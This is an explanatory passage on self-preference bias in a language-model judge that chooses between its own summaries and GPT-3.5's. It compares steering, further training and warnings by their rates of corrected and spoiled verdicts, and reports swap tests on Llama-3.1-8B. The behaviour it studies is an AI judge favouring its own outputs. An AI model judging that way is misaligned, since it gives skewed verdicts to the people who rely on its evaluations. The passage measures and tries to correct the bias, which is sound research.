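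Suppose a judge chooses its own summary 100 times, 60 of them rightly. The table shows what would happen at the published rates.

| Method | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, version that spoiled most | 39 | 56 |
| Steering, version that spoiled fewest | 39 | 28 |
| Further training on examples | 20 | 7 |

The first version mostly made the judge choose the other summary. It did more harm than good, much as a rule against funding anyone a reviewer knows would reject good projects along with bad ones. The second version did better, but it also reversed half of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly chosen GPT-3.5's summary. Further training reversed only 8% of those verdicts, so it looks like the better method even though it corrected fewer errors. Warning the judge about self-preference corrected no errors.

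It is also uncertain how much self-preference there was to remove. The later swap tests found an excess of less than 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions and code, and none in mathematics. On general requests the excess was about 7 points, although the model chose its own inferior answers 39% of the time. Many of the verdicts that steering reversed may therefore have been ordinary mistakes. Running the swap test before and after steering would show whether steering reduces the judge's extra preference for its own bad summaries or just makes it more likely to choose GPT-3.5's.
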